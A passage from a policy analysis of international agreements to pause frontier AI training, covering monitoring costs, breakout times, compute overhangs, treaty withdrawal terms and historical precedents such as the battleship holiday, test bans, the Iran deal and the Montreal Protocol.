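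Cheaper monitoring lets the agreement last much longer. If monitoring costs half as much, the two countries can cooperate until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, when too little time remains for a cheat to catch up. If it costs twice as much, they can't reach a deal at all. The agreement also ends sooner if the leader's government is slow to restart its programme after discovering a breach. A one-month delay moves the end from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

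The countries can also make the pause more valuable. Gan considers a deal that commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, verified by inspectors. In his example, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under the pause from 10% to 6.8%. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

With the monitoring in this example, a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of escaping detection long enough to catch up. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would require a detection rate of 0.192 a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. To be confident of catching a cheat, governments would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

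### Why near-equal rivals have less time

If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't rely on diffusion, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because its own research doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That rules out a deal at Gan's baseline cost, but not at half that cost, when a deal can work as long as catching up takes at least 3.45 months.

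If the two countries are equally advanced, any secret progress immediately puts the cheat ahead. A deal is possible only if decisive harm requires more than a small lead. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a cheat needs a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress to do that harm, but it can't start if a six-month lead is enough.

Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, close to the lead in Gan's main example. A larger lead would give the United States more time to respond. But if it also meant the United States would win more from a race, China would have less to gain from the deal. When Gan gives the leader 55% of the contested control instead of half, the agreement ends at month 10.8, and at 60% it ends at month 2.9. American chip controls could therefore slow a Chinese breakout but also make China less willing to keep an agreement.

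### What the model leaves out

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, not from measurements. The direction of the result depends less on these numbers. If the catch-up time keeps shrinking and nothing else changes, the cost of monitoring will eventually exceed what one of the governments is willing to pay.

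The model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it might expose. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security could therefore end the agreement earlier than in the model, or prevent it altogether, even if inspection required few resources.

It also assumes that catching up is decisive. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause. But even if the leader waits the full 36 months to restart, it reaches the most advanced AI in the model first, at month 39.6. So cheating wins only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower can use it to attack.

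Another weakness is that a government may fear a race too much to restart one. In Gan's scenario, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race in response to cheating, and the follower knows it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. At the baseline cost of monitoring, a deal works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

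Governments could also influence the growth in chips that shrinks the window. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If the treaty stopped the growth, the catch-up time would not fall. A halt that also limits chips should therefore last longer than one that limits only training.

### How a halt would end

Most supporters of a halt want development to resume once it is safe, but past treaties offer little guidance on when that is. Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental agreements and found none that was set to end once it had achieved a stated result. The terms mostly cover how long a treaty lasts and how a state can leave.

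The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons was to last 15 years, with a possible five-year extension. The ABM Treaty had no end date but, like the partial test ban, let a party leave after extraordinary events. The United States used that clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other states still dispute that withdrawal.

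Finke judges possible conditions for raising a compute cap by four criteria, given here in his order of importance. A condition should be accurate, meaning it is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it. It should leave states enough freedom to change course. Everyone should be able to verify that it has been met. It should preferably have worked in earlier treaties.

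| Condition for easing or leaving the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

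Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for ending a halt, but it is difficult to write down. Finke describes an AI system that was tested for 3,000 hours without any tester getting harmful output on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted the limits too soon. A count of AI incidents is simpler, but a low count during a halt wouldn't show that development would be safe once the halt ended. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause incidents deliberately.

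Finke would postpone the decision on how long a halt should last, so that the parties could first see how safety research progressed under it. He recommends a halt of five years, during which a new international organisation would propose conditions for easing it. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the halt by two years or let it lapse.

But a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait for the halt to expire. Negotiators could instead keep the cap in force until the parties agreed to raise it, much as the Iran nuclear deal restored sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Governments would be less willing to sign a halt that was harder to escape.

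Five years is also a long time for a fixed compute cap. Algorithms would become 243 times as efficient if their efficiency tripled each year (g = 3), or about 7,800 times if it grew sixfold each year (g = 6). Finke acknowledges that a compute cap alone wouldn't stop progress, so his five-year term would need a falling cap or effective limits on research.

He would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He has in mind a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips for a frontier training run and starts building a data centre. Since developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, a member state that gave notice when construction began could resume training before the outsider caught up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

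A longer notice period would give the remaining members more time to prepare, but it would also delay a member that had good reason to leave. It might encourage secret breaches, because only a state that leaves openly has to wait. The agreement would also have to ban preparation during the notice period, or a departing state could use the four months to install chips, much as Japan used its notice period to design battleships.

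### The race after a collapse

The AI Futures Project fears that a halt to nearly all progress would eventually fail and leave the world in a worse race. *Executive summary*, a blog post on its AI 2040 plan, quotes the group as saying that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". The group therefore prefers controlled progress, unless the deal is stable and more capable AI would do little to help safety research.

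Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Introducing Plan A*, citing the end of New START and the short life of the Iran deal. He thinks a deal that did nothing for fifty years would probably fall apart. He also expects that dangerous AI could eventually be trained on the hardware of an ordinary university laboratory, and that rivals could then no longer verify compliance. Preventing that might require intrusive controls on science and industry. He would therefore use the time a deal provides within a decade or two.

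A restart could be fast because chips might accumulate during the halt while companies can't train with them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists this "compute overhang" among the ways a pause can backfire. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the computing available for a run kept growing at that rate through a three-year halt, and algorithms improved threefold a year, the largest possible run when the halt ended would have about 3,400 times the effective computing of the largest before it (125 × 27). That estimate is probably too high, since companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them.

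A pause can lower risk even if progress is faster afterward. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a laboratory going through a period of very rapid progress. Pausing early in that period can lower the total risk, because the laboratory resumes with more computing power and spends less time at the dangerous later stages. Pausing after month 12.8 of the period raises the risk. The model assumes that the danger of each step rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If the danger rises faster than that, catching up after a pause could be more dangerous than never having paused.

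Governments can shrink the overhang by reducing the number of chips that can train models, as the hardwired pause would. If they halved that number over three years, while limits on research kept the efficiency gain to 1.4 times, the largest possible training run would have 0.7 times as much effective compute as before the halt. If the halt then collapsed, the race that followed would be slower, at least until factories made more chips.

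However, removing legal chips makes hidden ones more valuable. If a country hid 150,000 chips, as in the earlier Plan A example, and each side then cut its legal training chips to 300,000, the hidden chips would equal half the rival's legal stock. Cutting the legal stock is therefore safer after inspectors have found most of the hidden chips.

The prospect of a dangerous restart could also help sustain a halt, because it lowers P, the value of mutual racing. But a large stock of idle chips gives an advantage to whoever restarts first. Shrinking both sides' stocks removes much of that advantage.

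The fear of collapse is thus a good argument against a halt that lets training chips pile up, but a weaker one against a halt that removes them. A decade is not a natural limit, since the battleship holiday lasted more than fourteen years and the partial test ban has lasted more than sixty, though neither restricted a technology that was becoming so much cheaper to build.

### A breakout time for AI

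Some supporters of a pause would borrow the idea of a breakout time from the Iran deal. Governments would hold AI to a level from which a cheater would need two or three years to build a dangerous system, rather than stopping at whatever level it had reached. Even if the estimate were badly wrong, they might still have a year to respond. As in the Iran deal, they could trade one limit against another, for example by allowing better models but fewer chips.

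The idea is useful because it ties the limits to the time governments need, but breakout time would be much harder to calculate for AI than for uranium. The amount of computing a dangerous AI would need is unknown and falls every year, unlike the well-known amount of enriched uranium in a bomb. More capable models could also help a cheat develop their successors faster.

Suppose again that training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP, and that a government has hidden 10,000 H100 chips. Running at half their top speed, the chips would take about 3.2 years to train it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a government that starts a year later would need about 13 months, and one that starts after two years would need about four. If they improve sixfold a year, a government that starts after two years would need only about one month. To keep the breakout time constant under threefold improvement,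 inspectors would have to cut the number of hidden chips by two-thirds every year, unless limits on research slowed the improvement.

Governments might also try to lengthen the breakout time by deleting the most advanced existing models, so that a cheat would have to start further back. But *The Closing Window* points out that the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A government that deleted all its copies might still be unable to prove it to a rival. So a breakout time of two or three years may be possible only if governments reach an agreement before the models that would shorten it exist.

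## What the cases have in common, and what partial agreement is worth

No state in the cases so far won a contest by secretly building what it had agreed to give up. Four of the halts in the table below ended because a government no longer wanted them. Japan, the Soviet Union in 1961 and the United States in 2018 announced their decisions, while Russia tested a missile banned by the INF Treaty and denied it.

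| Halt | What stopped | Could rivals see a violation in time to answer it? | Could cheating be decisive? | Who stood outside | Where competition moved | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship holiday, 1922–36 | Most new battleships | Yes | No | Germany, Soviet Union | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft carriers | Japan gave notice |
| Testing moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | Saw it at once, but took months to answer in kind | No | France | Preparation for new tests | Soviet Union resumed testing |
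| Partial test ban, since 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Yes | No | France, China | Underground tests | Still in force |
| Biological weapons ban, since 1975 | Making and holding the weapons | No | Unlikely | A few states, including Israel | Secret Soviet programme | Still in force |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | Yes | No | China | Missiles on ships and aircraft | United States left after a Russian breach |
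| Chemical weapons ban, since 1997 | Making and holding the weapons | Yes for arsenals, no for small amounts | No | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | Chlorine, poisons for assassination | Still in force |
| Iran deal, 2016–18 | Uranium enrichment above set limits | Yes | Not within the response window | Israel, Saudi Arabia | Missiles, which the deal did not cover | United States left |
| Recombinant-DNA pause, 1974–75 | Some experiments | Mostly | No | Military laboratories | Permitted experiments | Safety rules replaced it |
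| AI companies' pauses, 2026 | Some training | Not from outside | Unlikely within weeks | Rival companies | Smaller-scale research, products | Each company decides |

Autonomous weapons are missing from the table because no state has agreed to stop building them.

### Conditions that the cases contradict

Nine cases are too few to prove a rule, but one case can count against it. The Iran deal shows that a halt can fail even when inspectors can catch cheats. The biological weapons ban shows that a treaty can survive without any inspection, though it didn't stop the Soviet programme. Inspection seems to matter most when a state wants the weapon and would give it up only if its rival did too.

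A lasting halt also doesn't require every major power to join. France and China went on testing in the atmosphere after 1963, but the partial test ban lasted because neither was close to overtaking the superpowers. An outsider only a few months behind the leaders in AI would be harder to ignore.

Unequal terms helped to end the battleship holiday and the testing moratorium, but an unequal treaty can last. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. It has lasted partly because of pressure from stronger states. Chayes and Chayes (1993) recall in *On Compliance* that in the 1970s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan abandon plants for extracting plutonium. Both depended on American protection. Because China doesn't depend on that protection, the United States could not hold it to an unequal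 halt in the same way.

A halt with no end date does not necessarily last longer than one with a fixed term. The INF Treaty had no end date and lasted 31 years, but the test moratorium had lost its end date by 1960 and collapsed the next year. It may also help if states can keep competing in some other way, as they did by testing underground. The chemical weapons ban is evidence against this, because members could not legally build any chemical arsenal, although the largest owners still had nuclear weapons.

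Cheating was unlikely to be decisive in any of these cases, so the table can't show whether a halt would survive if it could be. The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closest to an exception, since a secret bomb could transform the balance between neighbours that have none. Iraq, a member, ran a secret nuclear programme in the 1980s. The treaty survived, but it took a war and the inspections that followed to end the programme.

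The condition that best fits the cases is that each party must keep preferring the halt to a race. This explanation is circular if the only evidence that a government stopped preferring the halt is that it left. But in two cases there were earlier signs, since many Japanese naval officers opposed the 60% ratio long before 1934 and Donald Trump attacked the Iran deal throughout his 2016 campaign. Negotiators can therefore consider who might govern next, though they have little influence over it.

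### Which technologies states manage to limit

A list of halts leaves out the technologies on which talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to avoid this problem in *Dual Use Deception* by examining 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with, whether or not anyone limited them. Nearly all of these also have civilian uses, so Vaynman and Volpe asked what makes some dual-use technologies easier to control than others.

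Each technology is scored on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, whether military and civilian versions come from different production lines, where states deploy them, and how quickly one version can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses score high on integration.

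Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and what they see reveals more about things outside the treaty when integration is high. Together, the two scales help explain when Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is severe.

| Military and civilian uses | Spread of the technology | Expected result | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 |
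| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Agreement with intrusive inspection | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical weapons |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreement with limited inspection or none | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | A "dead zone" | 5 | Cyber weapons, modern drones |

The episodes add up to 29 because some technologies changed category. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both kinds of site under the proposed missile freeze of 1964, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and used well-known launch centres. The United States then stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with the change, but Vaynman and Volpe reply that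 satellites could already find the main Soviet launch sites in 1962. They attribute the change to the rockets no longer looking alike. Better satellites and the differences between the rockets probably both helped.

Space weapons became harder to limit as space technology developed. In 1967, when satellites were few and had narrow uses, the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials thought their own intelligence could check compliance. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. Armies and companies had also come to rely on satellites, so the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much. Three rounds of talks failed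 between 1978 and 1989.

Nuclear technology is hard to judge from outside, but it has few uses, and an inspector in a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or ships. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They still accepted inspection, partly because it would show Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.

The evidence has weaknesses. The dead zone contains only five episodes, and states may have had little interest in limiting some of those technologies, such as motor vehicles. One of the five did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because its verification was so poor. The verification was indeed poor, but a theory is hard to refute if both failed talks and a signed ban count as support for it. They also hold politics constant, so the scales help predict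 what inspection a deal would need, but not whether governments want a deal.

### AI on the two scales

The 24 technologies are all weapons or the platforms that carry them, so AI is not among them. Vaynman and Volpe discuss AI in their conclusion and put it in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any difference found only in the code. They also expect AI to spread through so many military and commercial systems that no state would let a rival examine its algorithms. Attempts to control military AI would then face "insurmountable challenges".

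That seems right for autonomous weapons, which combine drones with software, but it is less convincing for a halt to large training runs. Telling military from civilian use matters when a treaty bans one and allows the other. If a treaty bans every training run above a certain size, inspectors need to know whether a data centre is training a model or merely running one, not whether the model is meant for a hospital or an army. There are several possible technical tests for this.

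A data centre with 100,000 chips is closer in size and power use to a battleship than to a computer virus, so large training sites score fairly high on the first scale. The score falls if the owner can switch within hours from running models to training them. Using chips that can't train models would raise it again. All AI scores high on the second scale, because the same chips serve banks, laboratories and armies. Where both scores are high, agreements with restricted inspection are possible, as with warships and aircraft. Small groups of chips and research on algorithms stay in the dead zone.

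This approach requires states to give up civilian progress too. The plan to put all dangerous nuclear plants under international ownership avoided the same difficulty but required a similar sacrifice, and the great powers never adopted it.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest governing how states use technologies in the dead zone instead of which ones they own. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for a drone attack, but it offers no protection against a breakout that leaves nobody able to respond.

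### What a partial agreement gains and loses

If governments can't agree on a full halt, they may still agree to limit some activities or to stop for a while. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) uses the nuclear record to argue for such agreements. He helped run American arms control policy under President Obama, so he has firsthand experience but is also an advocate.

A partial agreement gives each side information about the other. Before treaties and inspections, American officials overestimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviets had and built more weapons than they needed, which gave Moscow a reason to build more. An agreement can also establish inspections that a later treaty extends. American and Soviet inspectors first worked on each other's territory under the INF Treaty, and the START treaties built on their procedures.

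A partial agreement can also delay further advances. At the growth rates used earlier (fivefold a year for the computing in the largest training runs, threefold for algorithms), effective computing reaches a thousand times its present level in about 2.6 years. If a treaty held training runs at their present size, that would take 6.3 years.

The treaty would delay progress less if companies moved their staff and spare chips into research on algorithms. If that raised the rate of algorithmic improvement from threefold to fivefold a year, the thousandfold gain would take 4.3 years. The shift would shorten the treaty's delay by two years, to 1.7 years. It would eliminate the delay only if algorithms began to improve fifteenfold a year.

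Displaced work may be harder to detect, though, so the total is not all that matters. Inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a better training method. Displacement can also be worse than in this example. The first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries then put several warheads on their missiles, and their arsenals grew enormously. START counted the warheads, but the two sides signed it only in 1991, 19 years after SALT I. Wolfsthal thinks New START may have left a similar gap by omitting hypersonic glide weapons, which can manoeuvre on the way to their targets.

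An agreement can do harm if it gives a government false assurance and the government relaxes, as the United States did with its weapons laboratories during the moratorium of 1958. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs demanded that the country stay ready to resume tests, and this readiness removed most of the danger but also much of the saving. A government might make a similar mistake with AI by cutting its intelligence work on a rival's data centres because the rival had promised to report accidents.

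The loss of political pressure is harder to measure. Critics of the partial test ban say it removed the fallout that had made people demand a full ban. Whether that makes a partial deal a mistake depends on how likely the full one was without it. Suppose a partial deal provides 30% of the benefit of a full one and leaves a 5% chance of getting the rest later. It is then worth 33.5% of a full deal, so refusing it makes sense only if refusal gives more than about a one-in-three chance of the full deal. If the partial deal provides only 5% of the benefit, with the same chance of getting the rest later, a one-in-ten chance of the full deal is enough to justify refusing.

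### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known partial agreement that grew stricter is an environmental one. Refrigerators, spray cans and foams once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments signed a convention that required them only to cooperate on research, share information and coordinate their policies. Chayes and Chayes describe how governments then went further. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they agreed to cut CFC consumption to half its 1986 level by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000 and to control several other chemicals.

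The governments planned for changes by including an article on reviewing the limits in UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), so they could discuss new evidence without reopening the whole agreement. According to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, governments amended the protocol five times between 1990 and 1999.

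Members also had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the protocol, so factories could not move to one of those countries and sell their CFCs back to members. Each country that joined left the outsiders with fewer customers and more reason to join. By 2003, 184 countries had ratified the protocol, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Montreal Protocol*.

Developing countries got more time to comply, and richer members helped pay their extra costs. Four years after the signing, only about half the members had fully reported their CFC consumption. A group of experts found that most of the others lacked the skills or staff to collect the figures, so the members offered them help instead of punishing them.

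Substitutes made it much easier to ban CFCs. Companies could cool refrigerators with other chemicals, so governments didn't have to ask anyone to give up refrigerators. A ban also created customers for the replacements, which some large CFC producers expected to sell. Part of the industry therefore supported each tightening of the rules.

Some of the substitutes caused new problems. Hydrofluorocarbons don't deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The current version of UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits them too. Governments could deal with this shift from one problem to another because they already had a treaty with a list of chemicals and were used to adding to it.

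AI has only a partial equivalent of the substitutes that replaced CFCs. Approved models could do much of the work that companies want from better ones, as the professors who propose a hardwired pause expect. But while a country wants refrigerators regardless of what its neighbours have, it may want better AI to get ahead of them, and an approved model can't provide that advantage if both sides have it. A hidden, more capable model might also give a country power over a rival, which a hidden stock of CFCs never did.

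### Whether states comply only with easy agreements

The protocol may also have required less than it seemed to, with governments promising to do what they were doing anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, point out that most of the reductions in CFC emissions came before governments had ratified the protocol. Its text, in the British foreign ministry's treaty records (FCDO, 1990), refers to controls that countries had already introduced.

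Downs and colleagues use the protocol in a wider argument against scholars who think states comply with treaties so reliably that punishment hardly matters. In their analogy, a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may play no more wrong notes than before because it has switched to easier music. A board member who only counts wrong notes might then conclude that rehearsals are useless. States also choose which treaties to sign, so a good record of compliance may mean only that they sign ones they can easily keep.

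The value of an agreement depends on its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT I mostly froze missile launchers at existing levels. SALT II required some cuts in launchers and bombers but would have let each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Neither agreement needed much enforcement, because neither required states to change their plans much.

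In a model of two countries that tax each other's imports, deeper agreements are harder to enforce because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the agreement. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures are specific to the example, but the pattern should hold whenever larger concessions make cheating more tempting.

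Trade treaties developed as this argument predicts. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also changed the procedure so that a ruling stood unless every member rejected it.

Chayes and Chayes had set out the opposing view, often called the managerial school, three years earlier. They assume that states generally try to keep their promises. Officials follow existing rules because rethinking every decision takes time, and governments help write the treaties they sign and feel some duty to obey them. When states fail, it is often because the text is vague, they lack money or staff, or the change takes longer than expected. In those cases, clearer rules, practical help and openness work better than punishment.

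They answer that states often make a treaty weak on purpose, then raise its demands as they gain experience. They also think a treaty can tolerate some violations, just as roads still function when most drivers slightly exceed the speed limit. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty, but the United States stayed in because the radar did not threaten the treaty's basic bargain.

They are more cautious about the evidence than their critics suggest. They say that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, and that the tendency to comply is a useful assumption, not a finding. They also give an example that supports their critics. Members of the whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but whale numbers collapsed because the quotas were too high.

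The critique is convincing for the treaties of the 1970s but less so for the Montreal Protocol. Companies may have cut their CFC production before ratification because they expected the treaty, and the complete phase-out was difficult even if the 1987 targets were easy. Still, treaties that start with low demands don't always become stricter. Mediterranean countries agreed on a plan against pollution by leaving out any serious restrictions on dumping, and Downs and colleagues report that pollution then increased.

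The history of oil tankers partly supports each school. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but nobody could watch every ship, and discharges remained several times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water to keep it from mixing with oil. Inspectors could see the tanks in port, and the port could detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Almost every owner complied. The new rule was easy to check and made cheating expensive, and it worked because it regulated equipment instead of behaviour. Chips that can't train models would apply the same idea to AI.

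Combining help with penalties makes sense for environmental treaties, and *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law* (Zaelke and Higdon, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion. A halt to frontier AI would be a much deeper agreement than most that states have kept. It would require them to give up something they badly want, which is when enforcement matters most. The good record of modest treaties is therefore weak evidence that such a halt would hold.

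### When a first step helps

A partial agreement is most useful when it limits something that rivals cannot easily replace. Under the battleship holiday, navies spent their money on smaller, weaker ships instead. SALT I limited launchers, so the competition moved to warheads, which were just as dangerous. A cap on the size of training runs would fall somewhere between these, because better algorithms can replace computing power, but not immediately.

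The first agreement is also more useful if it creates something that a stricter one will need. The Montreal Protocol established regular reviews and a way to add chemicals. The 1958 moratorium left nothing comparable, and when it ended, the two sides still disagreed about inspections. Even a weak AI agreement could be worthwhile if it produced a shared register of large data centres. Inspectors would need that register under any of the proposed halts, and a country could more easily hide chips if counting began several years later.

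Downs and colleagues suggest that small groups can often make deeper agreements than large ones, though they don't know whether states have to choose between a deep agreement and one with many members. Washington and Beijing could begin alone. Refusing to sell chips to outsiders, as the draft treaty proposes, would then work much like the Montreal Protocol's ban on buying CFCs, but only while the two countries and their partners controlled the chip supply.

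A first step does harm when a government relies on it for protection it doesn't provide. The oral understanding that humans should take part in military decisions could do this kind of harm, because neither side can check it. It would do little damage if each government kept planning as if the other might not observe it, but more if they used it as a reason not to negotiate on autonomous weapons.

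Withdrawal terms can reduce the risk. Many arms treaties let a member leave with three to six months' notice. Wolfsthal suggests a year or more, since building new missiles takes longer than that. For AI, a longer notice period would make it more important to stop the departing country from preparing. The remaining members would need permission to prepare as soon as they received the notice.

A register of data centres would give each government a list of targets in the other's country. Satellites already reveal many of the largest sites, so registering only those would add less risk than registering every small cluster as well. The largest sites are therefore a sensible place to start, though anyone cheating would be more likely to use the small ones.
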